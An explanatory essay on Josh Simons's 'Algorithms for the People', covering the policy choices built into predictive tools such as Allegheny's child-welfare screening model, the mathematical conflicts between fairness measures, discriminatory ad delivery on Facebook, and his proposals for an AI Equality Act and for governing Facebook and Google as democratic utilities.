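# Josh Simons's "Algorithms for the People": the argument and structure of the book

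## What is the book, and why does it call machine learning political?

*Algorithms for the People: Democracy in the Age of AI* (2023) is a work of political theory by Josh Simons about machine learning, in which computers find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. Courts consult such predictions in bail hearings, police forces consult them when planning patrols, and Facebook and Google rely on them to rank posts and search results. Simons argues that prediction is political because people choose how to design and use predictive tools (machine learning models that inform or make decisions). These choices shape the tools' effects on everyone else and favour some interests and values over others, so he thinks democracies should govern them.

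For the book, Simons drew on his work as a research fellow at Harvard University, a visiting research scientist in Facebook's Responsible AI team, and a policy adviser to Britain's Labour Party. At Facebook, according to a profile by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, he helped set up procedures for building machine learning systems responsibly. The book grew out of his 2021 Harvard dissertation, also titled *Algorithms for the People*, in which he set out to connect two debates that rarely overlapped, one about fairness and discrimination in algorithms and the other about the regulation of Facebook and Google.

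He became the Labour MP for Makerfield, in north-west England, in July 2024, and was a junior minister from September 2025 until the start of March 2026. In May 2026 he gave up his seat so that Andy Burnham, now prime minister, could stand for it. He seems to hold no public office now. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found that later Facebook posts claiming he had become head of policy in Downing Street were false (*Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head*, 2026).

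The eight chapters fall into two halves, which match the dissertation's two debates. In chapters 1 to 4, Simons discusses decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant or investigate a family. These chapters are "The Politics of Machine Learning I", "Fairness", "Discrimination" and "Political Equality", the last of which is named for his own guiding ideal and the basis of his proposed AI Equality Act. Chapters 5 to 8 concern Facebook and Google. Chapter 5 is subtitled "The Politics of Machine Learning II" and is followed by "Infrastructural Power", "Democratic Utilities" and "Regulating for Democracy", in which he argues for governing the two companies with citizens' participation.

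### How a predictive tool is built

Before a model can score anyone, its builders have to make at least four decisions. For a tool that advises a court on bail, they must first choose an outcome to predict. The court may want to know whether a defendant is dangerous or unreliable, but the tool has to predict something that past records contain, such as a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new conviction. Predicting missed hearings helps the court keep to its schedule, while predicting violent offences helps protect possible victims, and the two predictions may well rank the same defendants in a different order.

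The builders then need past cases for the model to learn from. Arrest records reflect where the police were looking as well as where crimes took place, so a model that learns from them can give higher scores to people from heavily patrolled districts. Police then patrol those districts more and make more arrests. Simons calls this a "pernicious feedback loop", in a passage that Thomas Klikauer quotes in *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*.

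Someone must also choose the variables, the facts about each person that the model may use. Leaving out race achieves little if the postcode stays in, because a postcode can act as a proxy for race where the two are correlated. Removing the postcode too may make the predictions slightly worse, and the builders have to decide whether to accept that loss.

The last choice is the threshold, the score at which the court acts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 defendants would miss their hearing if released. With a low threshold, the tool flags 200 people, of whom 70 would miss their hearing and 130 would attend. With a high threshold, it flags 80, of whom 40 would miss their hearing and 40 would attend. Raising the threshold therefore spares 90 people needless detention but leads to 30 more missed hearings. Statistics can be used to estimate these figures, but not to decide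 how many missed hearings one needless detention is worth. Someone has to make that judgment before the tool can run, even if only by accepting the software's default setting.

Simons argues that technical decisions about data and variables can entrench inequality or create it. In a review of the book for Boston Review (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu brings out a less familiar part of his thesis, that an institution building a tool has to spell out what it wants, and this "often surfaces disagreements" about goals that nobody had stated before. Simons grants that institutions sorted people by statistical generalisation long before computers, but he thinks machine learning changes the scale and speed of the sorting and "both amplifies and obscures" the power of whoever runs it. These claims are in some tension, since a technology that obscures power does not obviously bring disagreements to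 the surface.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff respond to reports of child neglect. Simons takes the example from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who wrote about it in 2018. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. For reports of other problems, ranging from poor hygiene to inadequate housing, a call screener can open an investigation or dismiss the report.

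The American Civil Liberties Union asked the county for its data and analysed the tool's design in detail in an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*. The auditors received records of children reported to the county between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 variables on each family, the weights that several versions of the model attached to those variables, and three months of live scores from early 2021. They could then compare different ways of presenting the same scores, and retrain the model without certain variables to find out how much accuracy the county would have lost.

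Policy first enters through the choice of outcome. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). On its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But removal is a decision made by an agency and a court, and children can come to harm without being removed. The tool also influences which families the agency investigates, and so which removals take place. Because the predictions partly shape the outcome the county checks them against, the ACLU auditors doubt that anyone can speak simply of the tool's accuracy.

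Software turns each child's estimated probability of being removed from home into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five per cent of the children in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top five per cent. Even at that score, courts remove fewer than half of the children from their homes.

Screeners see the highest score in the household, or a label based on it, rather than a score for each child. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the county's rules place the report under a "high-risk protocol", and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default. If all scores are 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the rules recommend dismissal. For all other reports, the screener decides. According to Hu, the office documents overrides and reviews them afterwards.

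The auditors illustrate the effect with an imaginary family of three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, whose score is very low. Because the eldest scores 18, the whole family counts as high risk and is investigated by default. Without changing the model, the county could have shown the screener all three scores, or only the score of the child the caller was worried about.

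That decision about presentation had large effects when the auditors applied it to the test data. When each child had a separate score, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at nearly every score. With the household label, 33% of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Family size does not explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

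The choice of variables mattered in a different way. Several of them record whether a member of the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Nobody can shed such a mark, however long ago the event was, and the marks fall unevenly:

| Record in the county's data | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
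| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The auditors measured what these variables contributed using the developers' own metric, the AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home than to a randomly chosen child who stayed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The county's model scored 0.739. It scored 0.737 without the juvenile probation data, and the same without any of the permanent marks. Yet dropping the probation data cut the share of affected families labeled high-risk by more than 10%.

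This is good evidence for Simons's thesis, better than a general argument about values could be. Two models that predict almost equally well treat some families differently, so accuracy cannot settle which one the county should use, and whoever chose between them made a policy decision. The developers seem to have been partly aware of this, since in a footnote to a 2017 report they called one of their cut-offs for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

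The numbers also show that better variables can help only a little. Among reports that covered five or more people, the model recommended investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the permanent marks, the gap was still 15.6 points. The auditors studied a version of the model that the county had replaced by the time they published, although they believed several of the same design decisions still shaped its successor. They twice asked the county for comment and had received none by publication. They also refused to call the tool fair or unfair, because any such verdict would tacitly rely on the values they wanted to expose.

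Allegheny County still uses the tool, which it says supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The county also says it has advised other jurisdictions that are considering similar models. By the time of the audit, largely the same researchers had built tools for Douglas County, Colorado, and Los Angeles County.

### The caseworker and the machine

Simons also worries about the Allegheny tool's effect on the people who used to make these decisions unaided. As Hu recounts it, he imagines the tool displacing a caseworker who has empathy, knows the local context and has taught herself the history of racism in the American welfare system. The thought experiment is meant to show what a score leaves out. A screener who hears a frightened or spiteful caller can weigh things that no database holds, and a default rule at 18 leaves her less room to do so.

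Hu admires the book but objects to this part on two grounds. First, she doubts that the tool raised the stakes at all. Decisions about whether to investigate a family were just as grave, and just as much the public's business, when screeners made them alone. To say that the tool made these decisions political is to treat the older procedure as natural. Second, she argues that Simons makes the comparison unfair by inventing a saintly caseworker. Real caseworkers have good days and bad days, are often badly paid, and have biases they don't notice.

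Hu cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who describes American child welfare as "benevolent terror" against the families it claims to serve, with caseworkers who join police officers in searching homes and seldom get a warrant. Hu suggests that if Simons had started from Roberts's account, he would have pictured someone closer to an unfeeling police officer and might have seen some good in limiting that person's discretion. She also thinks kinder staff would not solve the problem if the institution pursues the wrong ends.

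The county also defends the tool by comparing it with unaided people. Erin Dalton, its human services director, argued in remarks carried by NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that no worker should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year on very imperfect information. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the tool's ethics for the county, judged it appropriate largely because it was more accurate than what came before.

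Research on how staff behave partly supports each side. Cheng and colleagues, whose work the ACLU auditors cite, found that Allegheny's screeners sometimes disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. This reduced the racial disparity in investigations by 11%, compared with always following the tool. So the sensitive caseworker has some basis in fact. But Cheng and colleagues compared people who have the tool with the tool alone, and Hu is asking about people who never had it.

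Scores may also not displace judgment as thoroughly as the thought experiment implies. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, often by pointing out that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and didn't account for context, and they rarely changed their decision. Allegheny's default rule at 18 probably puts more pressure on staff than a score alone would, though a supervisor can still override it.

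Hu seems right about the stakes in this office. The tool did not create the county's power to investigate families, and the number of people affected, which Simons cites, is weak evidence that each decision now matters more. Simons could answer that a single model makes the same mistake on every call, while the mistakes of many screeners partly cancel out. That is a reason to watch the model closely, but it doesn't show that families were safer before the county used it.

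The more interesting reply draws on Simons's own claim about hidden disagreements, and it turns much of Hu's objection into support. If the politics was there all along, the tool's merit is that it made some of it visible. A screener in 2012 who held a father's old jail record against him may never have told anyone, and may not have realized it herself. Once the same suspicion had become a weight in a model, the ACLU could delete it, rerun four years of cases and count the families affected, which nobody can do with a caseworker's judgment. Hu comes close to saying this when she writes that machine learning "reveals" the stakes of institutional decisions, and she too thinks algorithms make existing systems easier to audit.

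Still, the disagreement surfaced only because someone requested the data, the county was willing to hand over the weights, and outside analysts had the skill and time to retrain the model. Many of the affected families may not even know that the tool exists. Simons concedes, in a line that Klikauer quotes, that the politics of machine learning often lies "buried" in technical details. His two claims are consistent if a model exposes an institution's priorities only to people who can inspect it, a condition he could readily accept.

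The part of Hu's criticism that survives is her demand for a fair comparison. She reads Simons as offering a choice among machine learning models, and wants the choice to include human systems too, with their faults counted just as carefully. That seems correct, and the thought experiment doesn't make that comparison. But Roberts's account also gives reason to doubt that the tool will restrain bad caseworkers. The model learned to recognize risk from past removals, which resulted from the decisions of caseworkers and judges of the kind she describes. If many of those removals were unjust, a tool that predicts them more accurately will perpetuate the injustice. The county would then have to decide what its child welfare office is for before it could say what a better prediction would be.

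## Why does Simons want political equality in place of fairness and non-discrimination?

If two versions of the Allegheny model are almost equally accurate, the county needs some other standard for choosing between them. A computer scientist might offer a mathematical definition of fairness, and a lawyer would turn to discrimination law. Simons devotes a chapter to each and finds both inadequate. In chapter 4 he instead proposes political equality, the ideal that all citizens can take part in public life as equals.

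### Why mathematics cannot settle what is fair

An invented example shows the trouble with the definitions. A court uses a tool to flag defendants likely to reoffend, and scores 1,000 people from each of two groups. The base rate, the share who reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
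|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Other people the tool flags | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The tool works equally well for both groups by two reasonable measures, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless member of group A as a harmless member of group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the imbalance follows from a simple identity:

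false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. PPV and FNR are the same for both groups in the example, but p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping PPV the same, but the tool would then catch only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300.

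Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants that Simons also discusses. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

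Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They required a given score to mean the same probability of reoffending in each group. They also required the groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof also covers human judgment, so going back to unaided judges would not avoid the conflict.

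As with the bail threshold, someone has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what happens to people with high scores. Wrongly flagging a defendant is serious if the court then detains him, but much less so if a high score leads to extra help, as with some of the scores Chouldechova mentions. Simons writes, in a line Klikauer quotes, that machine learning is "about society, not mathematics". The proofs show that there is a choice to make, but they don't favour political equality over other ways of making it.

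The feedback loop in policing casts doubt on the base rates themselves, because officials often measure reoffending by arrests. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If arrests follow patrols, 60% of recorded crime will come from the heavily patrolled district. If the department then divides its patrols according to those records, it will keep the same split indefinitely, and each year's data will seem to confirm it. If it instead sends extra patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, the gap will widen. Simons writes that such a loop "projects the imprint of injustice into the future".

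Leaving out race does not stop the loop. The founder of PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur, stressed in an article published by TED that his model was blind to race and ethnicity, but the article's author still expected a loop. A tool can therefore satisfy a fairness measure and still reproduce the inequality in its records. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examine this problem under European law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*.

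### A model that shows women lower-paid jobs

*A More Equal Future* (Simons and Frankel, 2022), a paper adapted from the book, uses an imagined social media company that sells job adverts to show where discrimination law falls short. The company's model learns from past clicks which users are likely to click on which adverts. Women on the site have tended to click on adverts for short-term service and administrative work, and men on adverts for longer-term manual jobs, which pay more. The model therefore shows women more of the lower-paid jobs. They click on the adverts they see, and the model learns from those clicks too.

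The company wants to correct this, and its computer scientist finds that giving the model each user's gender works best. The model could then, for instance, compare a woman's interest in well-paid manual work with that of other women. But the company's lawyers advise that American law forbids using gender to decide who sees which advert.

Simons and Frankel trace the impasse to two principles behind that law. Anti-classification forbids decisions that use protected characteristics such as race or gender, and anti-subordination forbids decisions that keep one social group under the power of another. Both principles rule out a shop sign that bars Black customers, since the sign sorts people by race and upholds racial domination. But they can lead judges to ask different questions about an employer who requires a certain level of education. Under anti-classification, a judge would ask whether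 the employer chose the requirement as a cover for race or had a legitimate reason for it, while under anti-subordination, the judge would ask how it affects the balance of power between groups. In the advert case the principles contradict each other, because the company has to use gender to stop putting women at a disadvantage.

According to Simons and Frankel, American courts have moved towards anti-classification over the past half century. Judges could long avoid choosing directly between the principles because nobody can observe whether gender influenced a manager's decision. With a model, however, anyone who has access can check whether gender is one of its variables.

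### What happened with Facebook's adverts

The example has a basis in fact. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for eleven kinds of work, from lumberjack to lawyer. They ran five versions for each job, with pictures of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All the adverts ran for the same 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so competition from other advertisers could not explain the differences in who saw them. Facebook showed the lumber adverts to an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, and the janitor adverts to one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

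Two further tests complicate Simons and Frankel's account of clicks. In one, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the target audience was the whole country, men made up 58% of those who saw the hidden "male" pictures and 44% of those who saw the "female" ones. Facebook's software had apparently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. In the other test, the researchers varied only the budget, and the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for the users whom others value most, and adding gender to a model of clicks would not change that. The researchers also warned that they could draw conclusions only about their own adverts, not about job adverts in general.

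American law then proved more flexible than the imaginary lawyers had feared. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a housing discrimination case with the Justice Department and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System". The system compares the people who have seen a housing advert with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts bids to make the two groups more alike. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, but the component that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. Meta can therefore pursue anti-subordination while formally respecting anti-classification.

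Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running identical adverts with and without it. The racial make-up of the audience missed their estimate of the target by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 comparisons without the system, and by less than 10 points in all 18 with it. But across all 36 comparisons, by race and by gender, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four out of six cases, both of the groups compared saw less of a hair-product advert. The settlement also counts showings rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly equal.

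Meta voluntarily extended the system to job adverts, where it had little effect. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advert as a job advert, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 60–65% without correction and 43–44% when they declared it as housing. That supports Simons's view that companies need legal duties. The researchers got better results for every group, at lower cost, by splitting the advertiser's budget by group. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also discusses this method, and gives the example of an advertiser who finds that users over 65 have seen too few of its adverts. But splitting the budget this way means classifying people openly, so the more effective remedy may again carry the greater legal risk.

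Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Meta, after the campaign group Global Witness investigated its job adverts in 2023. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed women "typically female professions" and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Carlotta Dotto reported for CNN. France's Defender of Rights ruled similarly that October and gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the French ruling. Both bodies found indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. On that view Meta was at fault for not correcting for gender, while the lawyers in Simons and Frankel's example advised nearly the opposite.

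### Political equality

Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* lists six explanations, including that discrimination relies on irrelevant traits, that it demeans people, and that it compounds earlier injustice. The chapter concludes that none of the six is complete. For Simons, discrimination is wrong because it damages people's standing as citizens.

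Simons and Frankel start from Aristotle, who held that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases "in proportion to their unlikeness". This principle gives no guidance until someone decides which likenesses count. In a democracy, citizens decide this through public argument, and their decisions are never permanent. Political equality applies the principle to power. Aristotle's contemporaries chose officeholders by lot because they considered every citizen fit to rule, though they excluded women and slaves from citizenship. Modern democracies give each citizen's vote the same weight.

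Simons and Frankel take a more demanding version of political equality from the political theorist Danielle Allen. In Allen's view, recent philosophers have cared too much about protecting people from interference and too little about their power to take part. The right to associate, for example, protects citizens from interference, but it also lets them gather and hold a government to account. Social and economic injustice can erode that power even where everyone has the vote. In the advert example, women who see only poorly paid jobs may end up with less money and worse healthcare, which may leave them with less time for public life and less influence over local decisions.

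Simons and Frankel offer this chain as plausible but do not demonstrate it. One link is doubtful. They expect the disadvantaged to vote less, but American women have voted at higher rates than men in every presidential election since 1980. They could reply that women still hold fewer offices and that turnout is a narrow measure of influence. Even so, a regulator would find it harder to prove harm to political equality than to prove a pay gap.

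Political equality is meant to determine which groups deserve special protection. Race qualifies because in America it has been among the most persistent grounds for excluding people from power, although Simons and Frankel call it a crude proxy for disadvantage. Geography can also qualify where people from poor districts face connected barriers in schooling, healthcare and housing. The protection can favour only the disadvantaged group, so women's disadvantage can justify measures that favour women but not measures that favour men.

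Institutions, whether public or private, have stronger duties the more they control what people need to live as citizens, such as security, health and education. A mortgage lender, or a social media company that distributes housing adverts, would therefore have stronger duties than a website that recommends furniture.

Simons and Frankel would place only a light duty on sellers of wedding cakes. They write that a baker who refuses a gay couple may commit an outrageous wrong but does not obviously threaten political equality. This fits poorly with their own example of the shop sign. Segregated shops and lunch counters also sold ordinary goods, and segregation there made it very plain to Black Americans that they were not regarded as equal citizens. The baker's case presumably differs because other bakers will serve the couple, so the duty would have to depend on how widespread a practice is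 as well as on what is for sale. Simons calls political equality "political all the way down", in a phrase quoted in Boston Review, and leaves such questions to public debate.

### The AI Equality Act

Simons would turn political equality into law through an AI Equality Act, which would place positive equality duties on institutions that use predictive tools. According to the passage quoted in Boston Review, these institutions would have to show "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their systems do not compound social inequalities and, in some contexts, that the systems reduce them. Simons and Frankel, who do not use the Act's name, describe a duty to take reasonable steps "to consider how best to advance equality". This duty is weaker, because a company could consider equality and still change very little.

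They would narrow the existing ban on discrimination to direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and make the ban part of the wider duty. An institution could lawfully use race or gender as part of reasonable efforts to meet its duty if strong evidence showed that this would reduce inequality. They compare the duty to environmental rules for carmakers, who must prevent harm and not just pay for it afterwards. Simons had already set out milder options with two co-authors in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021). A government could keep insisting on blindness to difference, or let institutions use protected characteristics in a few areas under an industry-led scheme.

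Before deploying a model, an institution would complete an equality impact assessment of the model's likely effects on different groups. Large companies such as mortgage lenders and Facebook might have to do this for every major system and send the results to a regulator, while a start-up might only have to write one evaluation a year and keep it on file. The regulator could be an existing body, such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or a new one, which Arif (2023), in *Book Review*, calls the AI Platforms Agency. Either could impose fines, offer tax breaks and ask for the underlying data.

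Access to data would matter a great deal. The outside reviewer of Meta's advert system relies on figures that Meta supplies, runs no test adverts and learns nothing about costs, so it could miss much of what Imana and colleagues found. Assessments made in advance may also miss problems, because, as Matias and Wright (2022) warn in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, nobody can yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will interact. A company could approve a model in good faith and find that it later creates a feedback loop. Simons and Frankel also want institutions to keep evaluating systems in use, which is probably the more valuable part of the duty.

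### How much American law would allow

Some legal scholars think American law already leaves more room for using race in algorithms than Simons and Frankel suggest. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a developer who uses race to find and remove bias in a model before anyone relies on it deprives nobody of anything, since nobody is entitled to the results of a biased model. Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that an algorithm may sometimes lawfully use race to decide which other facts to weigh. For example, if frequent changes of address predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, a tool that considered race could ignore address changes for Black defendants and judge them more accurately. Orly Lobel, in *Reply to the Dream Team*, likewise thinks letting algorithms consider protected identities can be the more promising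 way to combat bias.

Kim's argument applies better to repairing a model than to the advert example, where the company would use each person's gender whenever it showed an advert. Hellman's argument covers more cases of that kind. If either is right, Simons and Frankel have exaggerated the conflict in existing law, though a cautious company might still follow the lawyers' advice.

In June 2023, after the book came out, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering race in admissions. The case concerned competition for limited places, and the justices did not consider algorithms. Measuring racial disparities, or choosing between models that do not use race, remains easier to defend than using race directly. But the ruling badly weakens Simons's case that institutions could lawfully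 use race to meet their duties. Congress can rewrite a civil rights statute but cannot override the Constitution, and a federal law that pushed companies to classify people by race would face the courts' strictest review. Using gender is somewhat easier to defend because judges apply a less demanding test to it. Using geography is easier still, so Simons and Frankel's neglected category may now be their most usable one, although it is an imprecise substitute for race.

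In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever anyone intended. The order did not repeal the statutes, and individuals can still sue under some of them. But Simons and Frankel would assign the new duties they propose to agencies that answer to the president, including the housing department, whose action against Facebook helped bring about the 2022 settlement. Their plan to narrow the ban on discrimination also looks riskier now, because without the new duties, a law confined to direct discrimination would be close to what the administration wants.

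### Britain and the European Union

Simons and Frankel say their duties could be modelled on Britain's public sector equality duty, which dates from the Equality Act 2010. Public bodies, and private bodies carrying out public functions, must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. But a body that properly weighs equality and then decides not to act can still comply, and the duty mostly doesn't cover private lenders or social media companies. In January 2026 Responsible AI UK (2026) was still calling for AI legislation with statutory duties and equality assessments before deployment, much as Simons had.

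The EU's AI Act covers private companies and classes systems for targeting job adverts as high-risk. Once the relevant rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias and try to correct it, and under strict conditions they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. Some users of these systems, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, blame the opacity of AI systems for the weak enforcement of equality law, and the Act's record-keeping rules should help with that. But the Act does not impose a general duty to reduce existing inequalities.

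Ordinary European discrimination law may come closer to what Simons wants. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, describe a dating app company that suspected its own algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in 2023 that the suspicion was justified and that the company had to prevent the discrimination.

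## Why would Simons govern Facebook and Google as democratic utilities?

The AI Equality Act would oblige a social media company to consider who sees its job adverts, but it would not settle what counts as hate speech or which articles come first when someone searches for a candidate. Simons turns to those questions in chapters 5 to 8. Simons and Dipayan Ghosh (2020) published an early version of the argument in *Utilities for Democracy*, through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They disclose that Ghosh had been a privacy adviser at Facebook and that Simons was a paid consultant to the company at the time.

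### How the two companies rank

When someone opens Facebook, the company has far more to show them than they will ever read, about 1,500 posts for the average user by its own 2013 figure. Hundreds of machine learning models each predict something narrow, such as the chance that this person will like, share or click on a given post. Facebook combines the predictions to put the posts in order, and somebody has to decide how much each kind of response counts. An invented example with two posts shows how much depends on that decision:

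| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts the same as a like | Score if a comment counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Political quarrel | 10% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the weighting determines whether the photo or the quarrel comes first. Facebook also runs models that estimate whether a post breaks its rules, such as those on hate speech, and it ranks likely violations so low that almost nobody sees them.

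Google's founders ranked web pages with PageRank, which treats a link as a vote. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page's score is the sum of the shares it receives. Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. If the scores add up to 1, A and C each score 0.4 and B scores 0.2. A scores higher than B, though each has one incoming link, because A receives all of C's score and B receives only half of A's. The full formula also allows for readers who jump to a page at random. Google now combines PageRank with several other measures.

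A search result's position greatly affects how much traffic it gets. Simons and Ghosh cite estimates that 33% of search traffic goes to the first result and 18% to the second, though these come from marketing and trade websites and are probably rough.

### The objection to one-sided control

Every such ranking favours somebody. PageRank ranks a page higher when well-connected pages link to it, and Simons writes that it "encodes a kind of judgement" (quoted in Klikauer). Simons and Ghosh say that Facebook's way of defining and detecting hate speech has disproportionately demoted posts by African Americans. They attribute this to "several studies", but both sources in their note are news reports. Conservatives have accused Facebook of treating their posts as misinformation.

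Rankings also involve values that citizens disagree about. In May 2020, Donald Trump posted about the Minneapolis protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, and Facebook left it up.

Aytac explains in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* why a company can't stay neutral by giving people whatever they already like. A feed that mirrors existing preferences represents current opinion accurately, but it makes minorities less visible and so less likely to change the majority's mind. Accurate representation and a real chance to persuade are both reasonable ideas of equality, and whoever designs the feed has to choose between them.

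Simons's main complaint is therefore about who decides. Even if Facebook's ranking were excellent, he and Ghosh would object to Facebook's "unilateral control" over something public debate depends on. Simons calls this infrastructural power, which a company has because it controls systems that public life relies on. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. People disagree about whether that was an improvement, but American citizens had no formal say in it.

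This objection is stronger than some of the book's claims about harm. In a line Klikauer quotes, Simons writes that if people see too much lying and racism, "it is because Facebook built a ranking system that distributes and amplifies them". In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against blaming only the algorithm or only its users. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because rude posts got more attention, so both the feed and the politicians contributed. Simons could accept this and still ask why one company should set the terms.

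### How much traffic do they control?

Simons supports his account of the companies' power with the claim that their sites carry more than 70% of internet traffic. The figure appears in the 2020 paper and again on page 106 of the book. It comes from the blogger André Staltz, who in 2017 analysed data from Parse.ly, a firm that measures traffic to publishers' websites. In a note to the paper, Simons and Ghosh acknowledge that the figure caused controversy when Senator Elizabeth Warren used it in her presidential campaign, and they cite a rebuttal.

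According to Aytac's narrower figure for the same year, Facebook and Google accounted for about 70% of the visits that news websites received from other sites. This excludes readers who go straight to a newspaper's home page, as well as most of what people do online, such as streaming films.

The narrower figure still supports Simons's case, because his argument concerns news and public debate rather than the whole internet. But the figure is nine years old, and habits have changed. According to *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), 18% of Americans named social media as their preferred source of news in 2024, up six points in a year. Most Americans therefore still prefer other sources, and those who prefer social media now divide their time among more companies than the two Simons chose.

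### From grain warehouses to democratic utilities

Simons and Ghosh begin with the principle that private powers should answer to the public when they shape the basic terms of citizens' common life, which they call public accountability. They then ask which kind of law could make Facebook and Google do so.

Antitrust law, which protects competition, is the usual proposal for regulating Facebook and Google. Simons and Ghosh want to strengthen it by making cases easier to prove and presuming that mergers by dominant internet companies harm competition. But competition would not settle how anyone should rank political news. Ten smaller Facebooks would each set their own rules and still profit from holding people's attention. Aytac adds that breaking up a network can destroy what makes it useful for public debate, since people join to reach many others in one place.

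Simons and Ghosh therefore turn to the public utility, a business under special public control because the public depends on it. Economists now tend to reserve the term for natural monopolies such as water companies, but it used to be broader. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped the rates for storing grain, reasoning that the warehouses were "affected with a public interest". Early twentieth-century Progressive reformers extended the idea. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark included radio, flood prevention and public health among the fields that needed public control.

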